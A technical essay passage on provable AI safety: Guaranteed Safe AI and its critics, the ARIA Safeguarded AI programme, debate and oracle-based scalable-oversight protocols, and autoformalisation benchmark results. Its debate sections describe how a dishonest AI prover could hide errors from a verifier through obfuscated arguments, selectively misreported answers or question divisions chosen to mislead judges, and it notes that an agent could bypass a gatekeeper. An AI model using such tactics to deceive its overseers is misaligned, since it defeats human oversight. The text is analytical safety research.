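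The other way is for cases where nobody can give sensible probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that engineers instead specify a set of things a person might do and require the verifier to check every one. The engineers might assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to three metres a second. They then don't have to predict what any particular pedestrian will do, just as a bridge designer who sets a maximum load doesn't have to predict the traffic. But the set is hard to choose. A sprinting child moves faster than three metres a second, so the proof would not cover her. If the set allows pedestrians to appear anywhere at any speed, a car can meet the specification only by staying parked.

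The specification can be uncertain too. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and a measurable proxy for it may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimises for it. The framework therefore allows several specifications at once, or a weighted set of them learned from data. However, data about people's choices usually fit more than one account of what they want.

Since the model may still be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup when observations disagree with the model. A self-driving car cannot simply turn off its controller on a motorway, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe stop.

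They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three replies. First, the guarantee can account for doubts about the model, for instance by discounting for the chance that the model fails at each step. Second, an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model merely makes them explicit.

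The last reply is persuasive as a defence of writing assumptions down, because outsiders can then dispute them. The second is weaker than it appears, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can choose an easy one, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. An AI system might also predict the world well in ways that no human can read or audit.

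### DNA synthesisers and drones

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defence of the framework, names a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems in the physical world are out of reach, at least in the near term.

Dickson's first piece of evidence is that nobody has such a guarantee today. DNA synthesisers do not come with proofs that they cannot make smallpox, or drones with proofs that they cannot hurt anyone, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. He then argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person, and that somebody would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years to do this. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty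 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders of the programme answer that they need much less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has since described a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board would draw up. The theory of interactive proofs explains why this is a good answer. A DNA sequence is a string, and an approved list is a precisely defined set of strings, so "this sequence is on the list" is the kind of claim a machine can check without knowing any biology.

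But the approved list achieves less than the two papers proposed. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI systems for biochemical design to make only what was "provably safe for humans". One example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection still applies to these proposals. With a list, the board has to decide from biological evidence whether each new sequence is dangerous. Until it decides, the machine blocks the sequence, even if it is harmless and useful.

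Claims about drones can be divided in the same way. Engineers may be able to prove that a controller never orders a drone to cross a boundary, as long as the drone's position readings are right. A proof that the drone will never injure anyone would also have to cover wind, worn parts, false readings and people who walk underneath. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list provably valid sensors among the problems they want others to solve.

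The two sides also disagree about what a guarantee is. Dickson thinks the advocates are promising failure rates of zero. In a comment on his essay, Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may include probabilities, and that the approach doesn't depend on zero failures. He is right about the 2024 paper, but the 2023 paper does claim that violations would be "provably physically impossible". A probabilistic guarantee would still need evidence, because a proof of "at most one pathogen in a million orders" relies on the model's assumptions about viruses and customers.

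### What known physics supplies

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel worried that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this worry as one reason to think that nobody can prove an AI system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are probably completely accurate within certain limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. Omohundro, answering Dickson, goes further and maintains that physicists already have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary human experience, leaving aside black holes and the early universe.

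This works as an answer to Goertzel. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein replaced it, because the newer theory gives almost the same results for bridges. Dickson's objection is different. He says that the sciences lack complete sets of rules, but most of his argument would stand even if they had them.

The laws of physics describe how a physical state changes over time, so anyone using them has to know the initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so researchers have to infer them from data. Collecting that data can be the hardest part. Dickson points to a Google project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

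Even with perfect data, nobody could run the calculation, because models derived from fundamental physics have what Dalrymple and colleagues call "immense computational complexity". They suggest approximating at each level, as scientists already do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules, the molecules as made of atoms, and so on. But engineers usually determine how good such an approximation is by experiment. They know the temperature at which water freezes because people have measured it. A model built this way can be excellent, but our confidence in it rests on measurement as well as on the fundamental laws.

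Physics also contains no definition of harm, so somebody has to write one into the specification.

Omohundro's better argument is that people can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. Nobody then has to verify arbitrary programs, so Jilk's and Rice's theorems are no practical obstacle. Engineers already deal with a complicated world in this way. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep their circuits predictable. The method works for the things engineers build, but they can't redesign the patient who takes a drug or the people who read what a chatbot writes. The more an outcome depends on such people, the less engineers can guarantee it by designing the machine well.

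### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool used by about a million developers. He likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he first objects that nobody can usefully verify a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers could simplify the problem by treating the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the conclusions would not apply to the actual network.

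Neither paper depends on verifying the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly be conventional programs, written by AI systems or extracted by them from neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues verify the network's proposed actions rather than the network itself. A *gatekeeper* between the AI system and the world passes on only outputs that come with a valid proof. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to verifying the weights is sound, but these authors had already given up that plan.

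His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone who offers a proof relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough, so the problem has only moved. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He estimates that the proposal for DNA synthesisers would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

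Proving safety within a model can be useful even though the model's assumptions still have to be checked informally. A direct analysis of threats also relies on beliefs about the world, and if those beliefs stay informal, people can contradict themselves without noticing. With a formal model, a machine can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so experts can spend their time on the assumptions. How much this helps depends on how hard the assumptions are to check. A network protocol requires few, and engineers can test most of them. For a new virus, the assumptions include nearly everything that matters, so a proof saves biologists hardly any work.

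Hatfield-Dodds also rejects the idea that people could avoid dangerous AI agents by using AI only as a tool for producing verified software. He doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. And a user could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and carrying out the answer. A gatekeeper would help with this second problem because it checks an action in the same way whoever proposed it, but only if every action has to pass through it, and an agent running on unprotected hardware would bypass it.

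According to the published response to the critiques, the framework is mainly meant for AI systems so capable that people may no longer be able to interact with them safely, since the systems could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a cautious but sound description of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. This is the same problem as with the pedestrians but much worse, because nobody knows the limits of persuasion. Another commenter called the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible", and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second remark is mistaken, because monitoring tests the model, which the proof assumes is correct. Another comment was more hopeful and named software security as an area where AI could already help.

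### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was first author on the 2024 paper. He originally wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, by showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

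In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) he explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme would concentrate on tools for modelling and proof. The first demonstration he had in mind was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that the science needed to assume that advanced AI systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

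Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director. In May 2026 Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI to the tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

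Ammann's plan does not report any guarantee that the programme itself has demonstrated. Her main precedent is HACMS, an earlier American military research programme that used formally verified components. One was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers had proved that its code meets its formal specification. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. This is good evidence that verification can make software much harder to break into, but it does not show that the helicopter flies safely.

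The change of direction does not refute the original idea, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials. But the programme has started where the sceptics' objections are weakest, with systems that people designed and requirements that they can write down. Ammann also accepts that two problems the critics raised remain unsolved. She writes that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, a problem Dickson had raised using the example of the DNA synthesiser. For scientific models, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, she suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness.

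## The case for consulting human judgement inside the protocol

Ammann's plan still requires people to write a specification, and some requirements are hard to write down. Nobody has formally defined an unfair contract clause, but an experienced lawyer can usually recognise one. Some researchers therefore leave such concepts undefined and let the verifier consult a person about them while the protocol runs. A conclusion may depend on thousands of these judgements, more than anyone has time to make, so the prover reports what the person would decide in each case and the verifier checks only a few of those answers with a person.

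### Human judgement as an oracle

The theory represents the person as an *oracle*, which takes a question written as a string and returns an answer in one step. Every party may ask it questions, but none can inspect how it reaches its answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle for human judgement and for anything else that a program can consult but not analyse, such as search results or camera readings.

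In one of their examples, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find the studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. A computer can follow some of these steps exactly, but the oracle decides whether a flaw is "clear". Given the oracle's answers, there is a precisely defined set of study collections for which the plan concludes that caffeine helps. An interactive proof can therefore address whether a given collection belongs to that set, even though nobody has defined a clear flaw.

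When the verifier consults the oracle, a real person has to answer. The provers are AI models that predict what a person would say, so the human labour depends on how many questions the verifier asks. Designers try to keep that number small.

### Why sum-check fails with an oracle

At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated the engineer's formula at (17, 5, 40). Suppose the formula were instead "the pump is running, and an inspector would approve the valve settings". The inspector can give an opinion on valve A being open and valve B shut, but not on valve A at 5 and valve B at 40, because those numbers do not describe valve settings. Likewise, nobody can say how a person would judge a contract clause whose truth value is 17.

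With only two valves, the verifier has a way out. It can ask the inspector about all four settings, write her answers as f00, f01, f10 and f11 (1 for yes and 0 for no), and form the polynomial

f00(1 − x2)(1 − x3) + f01(1 − x2)x3 + f10x2(1 − x3) + f11x2x3.

This polynomial matches the inspector's answers at 0 and 1 and is also defined everywhere else. If she approves whenever at least one valve is open, its value at (5, 40) is −155, and multiplying by 17 gives −2635, as before. But the verifier needs all four of her answers to compute that value. If she also approved of both valves being shut, for example, it would rise by 156. With 300 valves, the verifier would have to ask her 2³⁰⁰ questions. The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier would have no way to check it.

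A cleverer protocol would not solve the problem in general. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when all parties are given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that it is false relative to a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips fixed in advance.

People's judgements, unlike a random oracle's answers, follow patterns that a protocol might exploit. But its designers would first have to describe those patterns precisely, which is the kind of formalisation they had hoped to avoid.

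Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes this rule as a starting point. The institute's researchers intend it for verifiers that resemble people, and say other techniques may work when a stronger verifier is available. They would also welcome an application that broke the rule, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. They consider relativising necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle that all parties share represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of machine intuition.

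### Two competing provers

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativise. The proof is short. Any problem in PSPACE can take the form

"Is there an x1 such that for every y1 there is an x2 such that for every y2 … the condition φ holds?"

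Each x and y is either true or false, and φ is a condition the verifier can check quickly. Alice claims the answer is yes and chooses the x's. Bob claims it is no and chooses the y's. They take turns in the order the variables appear in the question. Whoever is right always has a choice that keeps the answer the same, whatever the other does. At the end, the verifier checks φ once, on the chosen values. Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because working out who would win such a game is itself in PSPACE.

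The argument still works if φ consults an oracle. Sum-check needed values at points such as 17, but Alice and Bob choose only between true and false, so the verifier can ask a person the resulting question.

Suppose an insurer claims that, for every dispute a customer might raise, its contract has a clause that settles it fairly. Bob names a dispute and Alice names a clause. A person then judges whether the clause settles the dispute fairly. With 1,000 kinds of dispute and 200 clauses, the person judges one pair out of 200,000.

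This one judgement is good evidence for the insurer's claim only if Bob would have found an unsettled dispute if there had been one. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and try to win. Chen and colleagues object that real debaters may differ in ability, and that debate works only if one of them is truthful. The 2018 proposal itself assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

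### Debate with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced the unlimited debaters with ones that an AI system could imitate. In their *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

Their main example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Whether a passage is correct depends on human judgement, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. But paying experts to read a whole contract each time the model needs feedback in training would be far too expensive.

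For any computation that takes T steps and asks the oracle questions of length l, the theorem guarantees a debate about the result in which the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T and the verifier needs time proportional to l log T. The verifier asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large T is.

In the protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, and consults a person if that step was a judgement. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through them. Any objection he makes will fail if all her steps are right. So a lawyer might have to judge only one passage of a contract, whether it has a hundred passages or ten thousand.

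People do not always agree, so a second version of the theorem lets the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. Alice might state that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier polls raters and compares their answers with her figure. This version requires that if none of the raters' probabilities changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of questions then grows with K² but still does not depend on the length of the computation.

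With the constants in the published protocol, the verifier would need about 20 million answers about the disputed step even when K is 1. The theorem describes how the number of answers grows, and a practical version of the protocol would have to use far fewer. The three authors formalised the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

The theorems also require that the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people could have judged correct after extensive, careful analysis, and this condition matters more for superhuman AI. Debate spares people that analysis, but it does not help with a conclusion for which no such argument exists. An AI system might predict the behaviour of a new material very well without being able to give reasons that a person could follow step by step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list such cases among their open problems.

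They also expect developers to use human answers only in training. Once the system is in use, users would trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, so they would depend on Bob having learned to object when he should.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step may be impractical for a long piece of work. In a *recursive* debate, Alice instead divides her claim into a few sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice divides that one again. After several rounds they reach a question small enough for a person to judge. This debate is much shorter, but Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest Alice can exploit it by making an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that there is a mistake but neither can find it.

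In the standard example, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and asserts that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows one of her assertions is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has to pick the right interval about 300 times in a row.

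*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the mistake. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and state whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to his error. In the example, Bob can give each interval a 1 in 10 chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an interval without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. After a second such round, his error is about a hundredth, so Alice gains very little from hiding the mistake.

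An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about its steps cannot add up to a large error about its conclusion. Suppose her conclusion depends on a chain of 100 steps, all of them correct. Bob can rate each step 99 percent likely, which is only slightly wrong, and still claim that the chain always fails. His ratings are consistent with that claim because a different step could fail in each of 100 equally likely cases. Alice earns almost nothing for exposing any one of his small errors.

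An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's correct answer is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and that two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to change sides, which is a quarter of those in favour. If that quarter is chosen at random, each study in favour has a probability of 1/4 of changing, and the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

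The stability requirement limits what honest debaters can prove. A dishonest Alice still loses on average when her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. This puts many true claims at risk. One wrong step can ruin the conclusion of a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the rest. But UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that most computations in practice have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret the question before gathering evidence, and a mistake there could spoil everything that follows.

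The theorem also covers only the average over many questions, not each question separately. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof constructs that strategy using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a hard problem. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

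### Arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both of those limits with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument.

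In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers in a field support it. If she claims that 66 of 99 papers do, but most actually don't, at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false example. If she claims only 50 of 99, a single false example could reverse the majority, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

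Suppose the debate continues for five levels, with 99 sub-claims under each claim and ρ = 4 throughout. A full check would require answering about 9.5 billion questions. In one debate, a person answers a single question, and the probability of catching a lying Alice is at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Over five thousand debates, the chance of never catching her is less than 1%.

Following this protocol is the honest side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Honest debaters must again avoid delicate arguments, but a claim with a delicate argument may also have a sturdy one. The list of intervals without factors is a very delicate argument that a number is prime, since one factor refutes it. Repeated trials of a randomised primality test give a much sturdier argument, because a composite number fails most of the possible trials.

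Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If even the best way to divide a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a false sub-claim. They conclude that further progress will require giving up the black box. This partly supports the advocates of formal models, since giving it up means describing some structure in human judgement.

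### A single prover

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a truthful debater, so they asked what a single prover could do. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) had already ruled out a general solution. It shows that no protocol can provide short proofs for all computations that may consult a random oracle if checking a proof must take much less work than running the computation. This is true even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

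Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 10,000 clauses are, and the prover reports one bad clause as good but is otherwise honest. Every later step follows correctly from the reported answers, so the verifier can discover the lie only by asking about that clause. If it asks about 100 clauses at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. Debate avoids this problem because an honest opponent would point to the clause.

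Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to *robust* computations, meaning those whose result stays the same if at most a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and a random check of about 1/ε answers has a good chance of catching a false one.

In the most efficient version of the protocol, the prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic code that stops it from changing the list later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers. Known methods can prove this because it is an ordinary formal claim once the list replaces the oracle. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random and asks a person whether those answers are right.

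Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They suggest that designers can often make a computation robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This works well for a single question.

Checking random answers works badly for the 2023 paper's own example, a legal contract. Suppose five lawyers judge each of 1,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if a majority approves every clause. Redundancy protects against random mistakes, but the prover can choose which answers to misreport, so it can hide a bad clause by misreporting just three of the 5,000. The verifier would have to check about 1,700 random answers for a good chance of finding one of the three, which is more work than asking one lawyer about each clause.

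Their other protocol does not require robustness, but it assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs to ask only one question, at a random point. Engineers can turn a database into such a polynomial because they have all its entries, just as the verifier could with the inspector's four answers, but they cannot do this with a person. They could replace the person with a model trained to predict human answers and let the verifier see its code, but the proof would then be about the model's predictions.

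*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by having the verifier restore the AI model to a saved state between questions, so that no answer depends on the other questions. The protocol also needs a robust computation and about 1/ε questions, but no cryptography. In a trial with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions. The oracle was a simple image classifier, so the trial shows that the protocol runs efficiently but provides no evidence about human judges.

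*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) avoids the need for robustness by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover cannot forge a signature, so it cannot misreport even one answer, and the verifier needs no further access to the oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) similarly considers a physician who signs medical judgements or a laboratory that signs test results. The signer must be honest, must keep the signing key secret and must have answered every question that the computation relies on. Signatures therefore suit databases and laboratories that produce the answers anyway, but a lawyer would still have to read the whole contract.

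### What the oracle's answers are worth

These theorems concern what a computation would output given the oracle's answers, and none shows that those answers are right. If most raters overlook a serious flaw in the caffeine studies, a debater who predicts the raters correctly will defend the flawed conclusion and win, while one who points out the flaw will lose. If the question is whether a contract is fair, the protocol can establish at most whether the chosen judges would call it fair.

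Robustness gives some protection against human error as well as lies. If changing any 5 percent of the answers would not change the conclusion, and people err on only 3 percent of the questions, they reach the same conclusion they would have reached without errors. But UK AISI describes systematic human error as a major problem for debate and notes that biases are highly correlated across judges. In many of these protocols, the prover also decides how to divide up the question, so it can look for a division that leads to questions people tend to get wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether their theorems extend to an oracle that errs on some questions.

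Consulting people does not remove the need for a formal statement either. Somebody has to write the rule that combines their answers, and that rule may misrepresent what they meant. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the rule before the debate starts. In their example, the rule accepts a statistical assumption if most papers in the field are correct and support it. If 60 of the 99 papers rely on the same faulty dataset, a judge who sees one paper at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, and the rule will then count one mistake as 60 independent pieces of evidence.

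## Whether a formal statement can be shown to say what was meant

A written specification can misstate what people meant, and so can a rule for combining their judgements. AI systems are getting better at finding proofs, so one might hope that they could also prove that a formal statement matches what people meant.

### The regress

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that her formula, "x1 and (x2 or x3)", means what the plant's operator told her about the cooling system. A proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so she must first formalize the operator's words. She writes "the pump is running and the number of open valves is at least one", and a proof assistant confirms that this is equivalent to her formula. If the operator meant exactly one valve, both statements are wrong in the same way, and the proof does not reveal the error.

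The same problem arises for any informal idea P and any formula F meant to capture it. A formal proof that F captures P requires a formal version of P, called P′. The proof then shows that F agrees with P′, but not that P′ captures P, and any further formal version of P would raise the same question.

The regress shows that every argument for faithfulness has at least one informal premise, but it doesn't show that nobody can know what a formal statement means. People learn to speak even though dictionaries define words only in terms of other words. How much the informal premise matters depends on how obvious it is, and logicians have found two cases in which the premises are very hard to doubt.

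### Two near-exceptions from logic

The first is an argument from the logician Georg Kreisel's 1967 paper *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs*. It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true however we interpret its other words. The precise textbook definition covers only interpretations whose objects form a set. But mathematicians also talk about all sets at once, and the collection of all sets is too big to be a set. A sentence might therefore be true in every interpretation the definition covers and false in a bigger one. Kreisel ruled this out in three steps.

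1. If the standard rules of logic prove a sentence, it is valid in the informal sense, because the rules never lead from truth to falsehood under any interpretation.
2. If a sentence is valid in the informal sense, it is true in every interpretation whose objects form a set, because these are some of the interpretations.
3. If a sentence is true in every interpretation whose objects form a set, the standard rules prove it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

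Philosophers call this a *squeezing argument*, because it places the informal idea between two formal ones that coincide. Only the third step is a mathematical theorem, and the other two are informal premises that few people would dispute.

Kreisel also began with an idea of validity that was already fairly precise. Many people would call "the wall is red, so the wall is coloured" a valid argument, but it fails if one may reinterpret "red" and "coloured". Kreisel's argument does not cover that looser idea. Squeezing arguments are harder still to give for vaguer ideas. A contract clause is surely unfair if it lets the insurer keep the premium and refuse every claim, and surely not unfair if it can never leave anyone worse off. Most disputed clauses meet neither condition, and no theorem settles whether they are unfair.

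The second case concerns computation. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a formal definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute. For decades, most textbooks said that nobody could prove such a definition right, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich challenged this in 2008 in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. They laid down four postulates about any mechanical procedure:

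- It runs in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
- Its states are mathematical structures, and it does not depend on which particular objects represent the data.
- In each step it examines and changes only a limited part of the state, and the limit is the same for all steps and inputs.
- At the start, it has only its input and basic arithmetic to work with.

They then proved that any procedure for calculating with numbers that satisfies these postulates computes something a Turing machine can compute. The claim that every mechanical procedure satisfies them is still an informal premise. For example, a procedure that uses ever more processors in parallel may break the third postulate. But the proof has made the dispute more manageable, because anyone who doubts Church's thesis can now say which postulate they reject.

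### Evidence that a statement is faithful

People already had good evidence for Church's thesis before 2008, and anyone who has written a formal statement can look for the same kinds of evidence.

One kind of evidence comes from proving that independent formalisations are equivalent. Church and Turing defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. It would be surprising if both had missed exactly the same thing. But equivalent definitions can still leave out the same thing when they share an idea. The *primitive recursive* functions are those that a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. The two descriptions look different and are provably equivalent, but both leave out Ackermann's function, which a person can compute by hand given enough time. Agreement is also much weaker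 evidence if a single AI system wrote both formalisations, for the reason De Millo and colleagues gave about programs and specifications.

Another check is to derive consequences that the statement ought to have. A correct definition of "continuous function" should imply that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. If it doesn't, the definition is probably wrong.

People can also test a formal statement against known cases, as they did when they used Ackermann's function to test primitive recursion. The engineer could ask the operator whether the cooling works with both valves open. Her formula implies that it does, so if the operator says no, the engineer has found the mistake.

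*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which such a test would expose an error that Lean does not. A textbook defines n as the least natural number for which the equation x1 + x2 = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But no such n exists, because x1 = n and x2 = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. In Lean, the usual command for "the least number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the remark as a theorem. Trying n = 0 in the equation would expose the error, since x1 = x2 = 0 is a solution.

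They also prove that, for equations with enough variables, no machine, even one that could solve Turing's halting problem, can always tell whether a definition of this kind picks out a number. They conclude that faithful translation by AI is, informally, "harder than any computational problem". This conclusion assumes that the translator must produce something Lean accepts when the number exists and refuse when it doesn't. A translator could instead write "there is a least such n, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" without knowing whether this is true. Lean would then accept no proof until somebody showed that n exists. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that works in every case, and people rarely need one.

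These tests can make a mistake much less likely, but each relies on a person to judge whether a consequence is expected or a known case gives the right result.

### How often AI systems write the wrong statement

*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. Researchers used to measure it mainly by how often Lean accepted the output, but more recent tests show that this measure can be misleading.

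*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level, each with an informal proof, and required them to write a formal statement and proof of each. For each theorem, the benchmark has a hidden set of simpler statements, called *shadows*, which together amount to the intended theorem. For example, the shadows of "every multiple of 6 is even and is a multiple of 3" could be "every multiple of 6 is even" and "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3". In the forward check, Lean tests whether the system's statement implies every shadow. This fails if the system left out the part about 3. In the backward check, Lean tests whether the shadows together imply the system's statement, which fails if the system added a claim that was not in the original.

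The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools, produced output that Lean accepted for 61.8 percent of the theorems, but only 11.2 percent of its outputs passed both checks. The 110 outputs that Lean accepted break down as follows.

| Result of the checks | Outputs | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 20 | The statement matches the intended theorem |
| Passed only the backward check | 20 | The system dropped a conclusion or added an assumption |
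| Passed only the forward check | 5 | The system added a conclusion or dropped an assumption |
| Passed neither | 65 | Neither statement could be derived from the other |

The tools helped the model produce outputs that Lean accepts much more than they helped it get the meaning right. Without them, Lean accepted 20.2 percent of the same model's outputs, and 2.8 percent matched the intended meaning.

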